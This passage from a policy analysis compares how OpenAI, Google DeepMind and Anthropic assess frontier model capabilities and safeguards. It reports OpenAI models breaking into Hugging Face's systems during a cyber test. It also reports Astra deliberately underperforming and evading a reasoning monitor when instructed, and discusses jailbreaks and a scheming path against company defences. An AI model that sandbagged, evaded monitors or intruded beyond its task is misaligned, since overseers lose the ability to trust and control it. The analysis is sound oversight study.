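| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI used the last column and counted three of the four tests as above the threshold. Astra was above the threshold on the third test only because of the adjustment. That test had only 60 questions, and the gap between the two scores comes from 16 that Astra declined to answer fully. If Astra had answered those questions and got most of them wrong, it would have stayed below the threshold.

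OpenAI adjusts scores for refusals because a model that refuses would otherwise look less capable than it is. But Astra refused more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training. The adjustment can therefore overstate a model's capability. Overstating capability is safer than understating it, but testing a version without refusals would have given a clearer answer.

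OpenAI thinks that two of the four tests may be too easy for Astra and its predecessors, and that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. A company that has already applied the High safeguards has little reason to hurry with such studies.

### A capability test that became an incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part, and OpenAI did not find out about the break-in until a week later.

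OpenAI's later tests led it to believe that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the incident. This implies that the models were running without those safeguards, as capability tests often require.

A capability test runs a powerful model with its safeguards switched off, so the test needs its own protections. Neither of OpenAI's two reports clearly covers this situation, and at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards against misaligned models only for large-scale internal use.

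OpenAI previously monitored only the activities it considered riskiest. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extended the monitoring to every test and every round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitored work needs about 20% more computation as a result of the monitoring.

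### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had decided by 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

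The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the tests of capabilities and safeguards. Irregular, a security company, ran the third test.

| Evidence about | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Reverse-engineering programs, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Capability | Exploiting software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Capability | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
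| Safeguards | Refusing jailbreaks about cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Safeguards | Refusing jailbreaks about the most severe biological risks | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Safeguards | Attacking a decoy system instead of doing the assigned task | 56% | 0% |

The most persuasive capability evidence came from experts at OpenAI who gave Astra a goal and then only supervised it. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts noticed that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

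Other evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Someone who read the threshold strictly could therefore have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose caution, which is to its credit, since a Critical finding about its own model was against the company's interests.

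### The rule to halt development

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI stopped only some of its work on Astra. On 7 August it paused internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, some training and testing of Astra was going ahead under the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks and the company's largest planned round of reinforcement learning were still on hold. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large round that it had paused. The two-week training pause that Fortune reported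 was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not to this rule.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It had to halt only until it had *specified* the safeguards, and it listed new ones on the day it announced the finding, including isolated test environments, encrypted weights, tighter network access and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. At that point it also knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

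The defence is weaker on what counts as specifying safeguards. For cybersecurity, the framework called for "standards" that would meet the Critical level. OpenAI published a list of measures, but not a standard for deciding when they were good enough. It then judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase it uses for the High level.

OpenAI does not seem to have updated the framework first either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the document. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked the framework's name to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release, which is roughly what the company had said the revised framework would bring together.

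OpenAI therefore decided what protections a Critical model needed while it was preparing to release one. Companies make commitments in advance to avoid this, because a company about to release a model has a strong interest in the answer. But a detailed standard written in April 2025 would probably have left out some of the protections that Astra received.

### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

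The jailbreak scores in the table exaggerate Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models that it had told to get past earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes the result more convincing. The test covered only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers that screen its answers in the public product.

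OpenAI also tested the whole set of safeguards. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks that would preserve Astra's usefulness to an attacker, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. The company then acted to block them. The outside companies' results are therefore weaker evidence that the safeguards work than they first appear.

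In biology, the non-profit SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. Some of the remaining 17.1% of harmful requests may have produced little of use, so that figure does not directly measure danger.

OpenAI applies much looser safeguards to customers it has vetted. On tasks that involved creating a sample attack to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Defenders need this ability to decide which flaws to fix first, but the risk from these users depends mainly on how well OpenAI vets and monitors them.

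OpenAI also added a monitor that looks for signs that Astra is acting against a user's intentions. OpenAI says harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also cannot automatically pause some requests that developers send through its API.

On 22 September OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and relied on the safeguards it had already described for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had anticipated such reuse in its framework. But GPT-6 Sol itself resisted only 79.8% of the cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for Astra. Some of the classifiers read a model's internal activity, and OpenAI has to train those separately for each model.

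### Where the decision moved

Once a company treats a model as past a capability threshold, the release depends much less on whether the model has actually crossed it than on whether the model has reached the next one. Anthropic could release Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards only because it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out a higher threshold was becoming more difficult. Doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", so the company no longer relied on them alone and also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

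OpenAI is in a similar position in biology, where Astra needed only High safeguards because it scored below the indicative thresholds on all four Critical tests. On a test of predicting how changes to a virus's shell affect its assembly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It fell much further below the thresholds on two of the other tests. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and found three of them difficult to set, relying partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

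Critical is the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework. Once OpenAI had put Astra in that category, further findings about its capabilities could not automatically raise the required level of protection, and its release depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. The advisory group still has to consider how capable a model is, but the framework would not require a higher standard for a successor that was far better at breaking into systems.

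The precautionary approach shifted emphasis towards safeguards, most clearly for Astra, but the capability finding still affected what OpenAI did. The company tightened its controls on 7 August because it could not rule out the dangerous capability. If it had waited until it was sure, it would have kept the weaker controls for another 25 days.

### Abilities a model might hide

A company that places a model below a threshold has to trust that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. OpenAI checked whether it would notice if Astra deliberately underperformed. It told Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that could read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught almost all of the deliberately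 wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect an attempt by Astra to underperform secretly. This hardly affects the cybersecurity finding, because OpenAI already put Astra in the highest category. It matters more for the conclusions that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

There is no evidence that Astra underperformed in those tests. It underperformed in this experiment because OpenAI told it to, and it did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI merely mentioned that someone was monitoring it. A version of Astra without refusals also scored below the Critical thresholds in biology, but that version could presumably underperform too, so its scores do not remove the doubt.

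The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. If a model can do more without writing down its reasoning, a monitor that reads that reasoning has less evidence to use. The institute did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors, and it could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

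### What outsiders can check

Neither company seems to have published a full internal Capability Report or Safeguards Report for any of these releases. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI published the test results in a system card, and no Safeguards Report was required. For Astra, OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the system card as a "public summary" of an internal Safeguards Report. It says the full version has more details, such as information that could help attackers.

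Anthropic came closer to publishing a separate safeguards report, because it described its ASL-3 protections in their own document. In October 2025 it also completed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, which it published with redactions and a review by METR (Anthropic, 2025). The review is useful because it comes from outside the company. But the report appeared months after the model's release, and Anthropic did not need it to justify that release under its policy.

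The summary for Astra describes in detail the threats OpenAI considered and the tests it ran, and it discloses several weaknesses. But it has no section on residual risk, which the framework requires the internal report to assess. It states that the advisory group made a recommendation and that OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient, but not how much risk the leadership accepted or whether anyone in the group disagreed.

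How OpenAI organises this work is unclear from outside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, a month before the Astra finding. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Outsiders can do more to test claims about safeguards than claims about capabilities. Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, and a single effective one would show a gap in the safeguards. Several of the cybersecurity tests are also public, but an ordinary customer can run them only on Astra with its safeguards in place, when the model refuses and the product blocks answers. A low score could mean either that Astra lacked the ability or that the safeguards had worked. A tester needs a version without safeguards to tell which. SecureBio had one for biology, but only because OpenAI chose to provide it.

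## Google DeepMind's safety case and its assessments before and after safeguards

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assesses a model's risk first without safeguards and then with them, but it has never required a Capability Report or a Safeguards Report. Since February 2025, it has also required staff to make a safety case for some models, arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Four versions of the framework

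Google's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Google introduced its current safety-case procedure in version 2.0, in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets out the steps for a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level, or CCL, for misuse:

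1. Staff develop a set of safeguards over several rounds of improvement.
2. While doing so, they write a safety case, "an assessable argument" that the severe risks from the model's critical capabilities are down to an acceptable level.
3. A corporate governance body reviews the safety case, and Google makes the model generally available only if this body approves.
4. After the release, staff keep reviewing and updating both the safeguards and the safety case.

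Writing the argument alongside the safeguards is a good idea because staff who find a gap in the argument can still change the product. But the approval rule in this version applied only to general availability, so a preview for a few customers presumably would not have needed approval.

Google said it made the change because "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process". The word "all" suggests that some capabilities had received less thorough mitigation under the first version. This is a reason to apply the procedure widely, but Google did not explain why it chose a safety case or why it assesses capabilities first.

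Google also did not mention Anthropic, which had introduced its two reports less than four months earlier. It credited only unnamed experts in industry, academia and government. A footnote in the 2026 version links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as part of a "broader conversation" that informed Google's, but Google does not say what it took from either. Anthropic had named safety-case methods as an inspiration for its own reports, so the two companies may have drawn on the same engineering tradition.

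*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of the framework in September 2025. Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities, since such deployments can be dangerous even if no customer uses the models.

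Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. It was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in late July, and Google does not seem to have published another since.

### The assessment without safeguards

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first identifies the risks its models could pose. It then assesses inherent risk, applies safeguards (which it calls mitigations), assesses residual risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable.

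The main part of the inherent risk assessment is a "critical capability assessment", which Google carries out before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each CCL. They try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, so that the results also cover systems others might build with it.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to allow for progress before the next full assessment. As an invented example, suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 80% on some test, and Google expects scores to rise by up to 15 points before it tests again. It would set the alert at 65%, so a model that scored 70% would trigger the alert even though it was still below the CCL.

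Google then analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but it also allows Google to change the threshold after a model has crossed it, without requiring agreement from anyone outside the company.

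Google uses a lighter check for later versions of a model. After each round of post-training, staff compare the new version with the last fully assessed one on measures such as size and general benchmark scores. They repeat the full assessment only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. In 2024 Google aimed to test at fixed intervals of computation and fine-tuning, but version 3.1 of its framework sets no fixed interval. If followed, the comparison with the last fully assessed version should still prevent a series of small improvements from escaping a full assessment, as could happen if staff compared each version with its immediate predecessor.

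Google can also skip the full assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Its governance function must then find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability level. If that level is a CCL, the finding includes a safety case. This resembles Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, because both companies assume the model has the dangerous capability and ask whether the release would still be safe.

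Google argues that AI research is different because nobody else is likely to try much harder than Google to speed it up with Google's models. Google therefore also uses its own rate of progress as evidence. This makes sense, but a model reaches the first CCL in this area only when someone *has used* it to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Google can therefore confirm that a model has crossed this threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

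### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for risks that are "significant" but not "severe". Google does not quantify either term. One TCL, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, applies to models that could help people with low to medium resources carry out attacks causing significant harm.

The other TCL concerns stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant facts about where the model is running). A model reaches this level if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

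The definition of this second level therefore includes the precautionary default. Google does not say what it will do at its other levels if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's 2024 policy had such a default for every threshold.

### The assessment with safeguards

A model that reaches none of these levels needs no residual risk assessment, because Google deems its risk acceptable. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google can therefore skip the closer look at safeguards on the strength of a capability finding. The requirements for other models depend on which level they have reached:

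| Level reached | Uses that need an acceptable residual risk | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| TCL for weapons | External release | No |
| CCL for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | External release | Yes |
| TCL for stealth and situational awareness | External release and high-risk internal use | No |
| CCL for AI research | External release and high-risk internal use | Yes |

For misuse, staff estimate the residual risk using tests of the safeguards and other factors, such as how many people will have access and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. They also consider what would happen if the model improved after the assessment or if someone disabled the safeguards. Google then asks whether the release would raise the likelihood of harm by more than an acceptable amount.

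For the stealth TCL, Google can instead accept the risk because the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Such a model could be able to undermine oversight and still need no extra protection. Clymer and colleagues called this kind of argument trustworthiness and considered it hard to support.

Google still has to judge security separately. For misuse CCLs, its rule amounts to:

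**Acceptable for external release = acceptable residual risk, supported by a safety case, AND adequate security**

**Adequate security = the recommended level OR another level that Google judges adequate OR an open release whose benefits outweigh its risks**

The second option makes the first much less binding, because Google can always judge a lower level adequate. It might do so if, for example, other companies protect similar models no better. The third option allows Google to publish a model's weights if the residual risk is acceptable, which would be difficult to show for a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone could try to remove.

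### How the safety case differs from a Safeguards Report

In May 2025 Anthropic published a redacted version of one of its Safeguards Reports. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards "qualify for" the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. A Google safety case would instead have to argue that the severe risks themselves are acceptably low.

| | Google's safety case, version 3.1 | Anthropic's Safeguards Report, 2024 | OpenAI's Safeguards Report, 2025 |
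|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The severe risks from the model's critical capabilities are at an acceptable level | The safeguards meet a fixed standard | No fixed claim; the report supplies evidence on whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Scope | The deployment of a model, including who will use it and, for misuse, what rival models can do | One standard, for either deployment or security | One deployment, including its security controls and residual risk |
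| Trigger | The model reaches a CCL | The company cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold | The advisory group finds that the model has crossed a threshold |

Google's claim is the most useful of the three to a decision-maker because it is about risk rather than compliance. OpenAI's report is similar because it must also assess residual risk. But a safety case must connect the evidence to a conclusion, and OpenAI's staff can complete their report without doing so.

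A weakness of Google's version is that it lists considerations that its assessment "could take into account", whereas Anthropic listed criteria that its safeguards had to meet. A safety case could omit one of Google's considerations without breaking any rule. Google also doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and writes that the decision should balance "safety with innovation".

The other notable gap is in security, where Google relies on penetration tests and similar checks. Its safety case covers the deployment safeguards, and Google doesn't explicitly require a written argument that the model weights could not be stolen.

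It is also unclear who approves the safety case. Google refers to "the appropriate governance function", and its single paragraph on governance doesn't name a person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the new version an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and notes the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, by contrast, identify the responsible executive.

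### Security, internal use and rival models

Google takes its security levels from RAND, a research organisation that graded protections for model weights by the attackers they should stop. For all three misuse CCLs, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This level sets a more ambitious goal for insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and is clearer than OpenAI's list of practices, but it is only a recommendation.

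Google does not recommend stronger security for model weights to address biological weapons risk because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal them. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that a more skilled thief could steal the weights and publish them, although Google mentions leaks as a danger in the same passage.

For AI research, Google recommends security Level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates progress and Level 4 for one that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. It says the whole industry must adopt Level 4. In February 2025, Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. That is true of the benefit to society, but Google's security still makes its own model harder to steal.

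Google's rules for internal use are stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. At the High threshold for AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. At the comparable level, Google also requires a safety case before external release and before high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. Anthropic's 2024 Deployment Standard also covered use by employees.

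Google's only deadline for a critical capability assessment is the first external release. A model might therefore do high-risk work inside the company before Google has established that such work needs a safety case. Google says it also assesses models during development "as appropriate", which may prevent this but is not guaranteed to.

For misuse, Google requires no extra safeguards for internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. Further development depends only on adequate security, not on deployment safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, had a rule to halt development at the Critical level.

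Google defines its misuse levels by comparison with a world without generative AI, so the existence of a rival's model can't keep Google's from reaching a CCL. Once a model has reached one, however, staff may consider rival models when they estimate residual risk. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models with weak safeguards are already public.

This reasoning is partly right. Suppose five companies offer models with the same dangerous ability, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of defeating the safeguards on each. The chance of defeating at least one is about 41%. A sixth model raises it to about 47%. That increase of about 6 percentage points is smaller than the 10 points the model would add if it were the only one, but it is far from zero. If every company reasons this way, the total risk keeps growing.

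Google treats rival models as an ordinary factor in the assessment, so it does not require a public announcement or board approval. OpenAI requires a public announcement when it formally lowers its safeguards, and Anthropic requires board approval. But Google does not list rival models among its considerations for AI research and misalignment, where a company's own internal use may be the main danger.

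### What Google publishes about its Gemini models

Google does not promise in its framework to publish its safety cases or residual risk assessments. Outsiders have to rely on its model cards and longer safety reports. The cards give "essential information", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and Google may update them as a model changes.

The longer reports show more of the reasoning. In its framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes how it looked for ways the model could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It used published research, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of its own staff, and called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". If Google does not know how much harm an attack would cause, it can't be confident about the risk either before or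 after safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separates the two assessments most clearly. For each area of misuse, it describes the threats and then assesses the model against the relevant capability levels. A separate, later part evaluates the coverage of the misuse safeguards and their resistance to jailbreaks. At Anthropic in 2024, the same material might have gone into a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report.

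The misuse capability assessments take up 34 pages and the safeguards evaluations eight. Page counts are a crude measure, and the capability part covers more areas. But manipulation takes up about 15 of the 34 pages and has no section of its own in the safeguards evaluations, which are divided into cybersecurity and chemical, biological and related threats. Neither part has a heading for residual risk, so a reader who wants Google's overall judgement about misuse has to put it together from the separate conclusions.

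Google's treatment of AI research is more unified. It assesses Argon against its capability levels, then adds "holistic" assessments of the risks from AI research and from loss of control, and gives the key assumptions behind the loss-of-control assessment. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. The finding on acceleration is directly relevant to the acceleration CCL, but outsiders have little means of checking Google's internal progress.

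*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was first offering the model to selected cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google lists this programme among the mitigations in its safety report. Although this version has no guardrails, restricting who can use it is itself a safeguard, as with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to a wider audience.

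### An outside review of Google's scheming safety case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was *unable* to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The document is therefore closer to a Capability Report than to the safety cases in Google's framework, which concern models that have reached a CCL and need safeguards.

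The argument has two premises:

**Severe harm through scheming requires top human-level stealth AND situational awareness**

**Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth OR sufficient situational awareness**

If both are true, the conclusion follows. The structure also provides some redundancy, since the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. If Google's tests had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model on each ability, and the errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong would be 1%. But a model that deliberately underperformed could cause both errors at once, and the redundancy doesn't help if the first premise is false.

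Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their team of six spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for testing safety arguments that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They read the case independently, modelled the system and worked out how it could cause harm. Then they looked for flaws in each step of the argument and argued for the opposite conclusion. Google clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

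The reviewers praised the clear structure and the thoughtful tests, which Google had made public. They also found the case's argument more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They objected mainly to the first premise, which Google supported partly by claiming that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Google described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found neither, only a short analogy with the oversight of employees.

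They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with privileged access made a change that ordinary controls failed to stop, without needing exceptional stealth.

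The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues chose as a threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, though, whereas a saboteur would need to disguise a harmful change well enough to get it approved. That may take some stealth, but Google would still have to show that it takes as much as the most skilled humans have.

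Google had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers needed their own definition, which included the $1 billion figure. It also included 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold is far higher, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could pass a safety case that uses one definition and fail one that uses the other.

Google said its safety case covered "internal deployment", but did not say whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5, or had written it only as research. If it was only research, some of the omissions are easier to excuse, but outsiders can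 learn little from it about how Google makes deployment decisions.

The case may also soon stop applying. It relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which Google is actively trying to improve because it makes models more useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted Google to state what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held. They also described a path to harm that assessing a single model could miss, in which today's model weakens the company's defences and a more capable successor exploits the weakness.

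From this experience, they concluded that outside reviewers need the following from a developer:

- The decision that the safety case supports and the risks it covers
- A definition of the harm it rules out, with reasons for choosing it
- A description of the system and of who will use it, for what and under what oversight
- How long the case remains valid, and why
- The company's underlying analyses of hazards, risks and safety requirements

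They also recommend that reviewers work out the paths to harm themselves before comparing their results with the company's. This is sensible, since reviewers who start from the company's list may miss the same paths the company missed. Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise instructive but could not use its output directly.

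The review took about four months of one person's work, which is a small expense for a company like Google. Three months may be too long to wait before a launch, but Google could ask for a review while it is still developing the safeguards and writing the case. It has not committed to doing so. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says only that it "may" involve outsiders in its assessments where appropriate. It aims to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which would exclude any model whose safety case Google had already accepted.

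## Anthropic's replacement of the two reports with one Risk Report in 2026

Anthropic stopped requiring Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. It now writes a single Risk Report, which covers what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.

On the same day, Anthropic made another change, which drew more criticism than the merger. Version 3.0 dropped the previous version's public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic could have made either change without the other, so an argument for merging the documents is not necessarily an argument for loosening the commitments.

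### What a Risk Report contains

Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to include the following in every Risk Report:

- The threats it assesses, and why it chose them
- Evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour
- The safeguards in place and how effective they are
- The risk that remains from each threat despite those safeguards
- An assessment of the overall risk
- Whether the benefits justify the risk, and why
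- Notable changes to its safeguards since the last report

A Risk Report covers every model that the public can use, plus any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the public ones. It always includes internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each of the 2024 reports covered only one model or one standard of protection.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so it can release a model without waiting for the next report. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion of how that model changes the analysis, for example in the system card. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish this discussion.

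The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024 they had to inform both bodies before going ahead with a release, but this advance notice is no longer guaranteed. The board and the Trust must now both approve the report if Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating high risk but goes ahead largely because its own models add little to it. In that case, Anthropic must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to press for regulation.

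### What remains of the separation

Anthropic published its first Risk Report together with the new policy. The report had a section on each of four threats, with separate headings for the models' capabilities and for the safeguards. In the section on sabotage, Anthropic explicitly left safeguards out when describing what the model could do. Under a further heading, it considered capabilities and safeguards together to assess the risk.

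Anthropic still assesses capabilities and safeguards separately, much as Google DeepMind does, but it has dropped the requirement to reach a particular conclusion about each before a release. It has also added a written judgement of the remaining risk.

| | Two reports, 2024 | Risk Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required conclusion | The model is far enough below the thresholds, or the safeguards meet the standard | None; Anthropic describes the risk, whatever its level |
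| Timing | Before deployment | Every three to six months |
| Remaining risk | No separate estimate | An assessment for each threat and overall |
| Unclear evidence about capability | Treat the model as past the threshold | No general rule |
| Inadequate safeguards | Restrict the model and the training of stronger ones | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Publication | Summaries | The report itself, with redactions |

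Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. But it now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe protections it already has. For more capable models, it considers a list of required controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

Version 3.0 does require Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its protections match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about other companies to tell whether these rules apply.

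### Reasons for a single document

Anthropic has said little directly about why it merged the reports. In its announcement, it called the Safeguards Report it published in May 2025 a "proto-Risk Report" and said that writing it had helped the company understand the risks and explain them to the public. In the first Risk Report, Anthropic added that considering models and safeguards together would show how it arrived at its overall assessments.

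A better reason is that the old thresholds had become ambiguous, although Anthropic mentioned this mainly to explain why the thresholds had not persuaded others to act. By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

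This was a serious problem for a Capability Report, in which Anthropic had to attest that a model was far enough from every threshold. It could not honestly do so for a model in what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". The 2024 default let the company proceed by treating the model as dangerous, but it did not establish how much risk the model posed. To estimate that risk, staff have to consider what the model might be able to do together with the safeguards that would limit the damage.

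GovAI also points out that the old arrangement gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because it would then have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Removing those consequences makes it easier for staff to be candid about a model's capabilities, but it also means the company has less to lose from an alarming finding.

### Reasons for looser commitments

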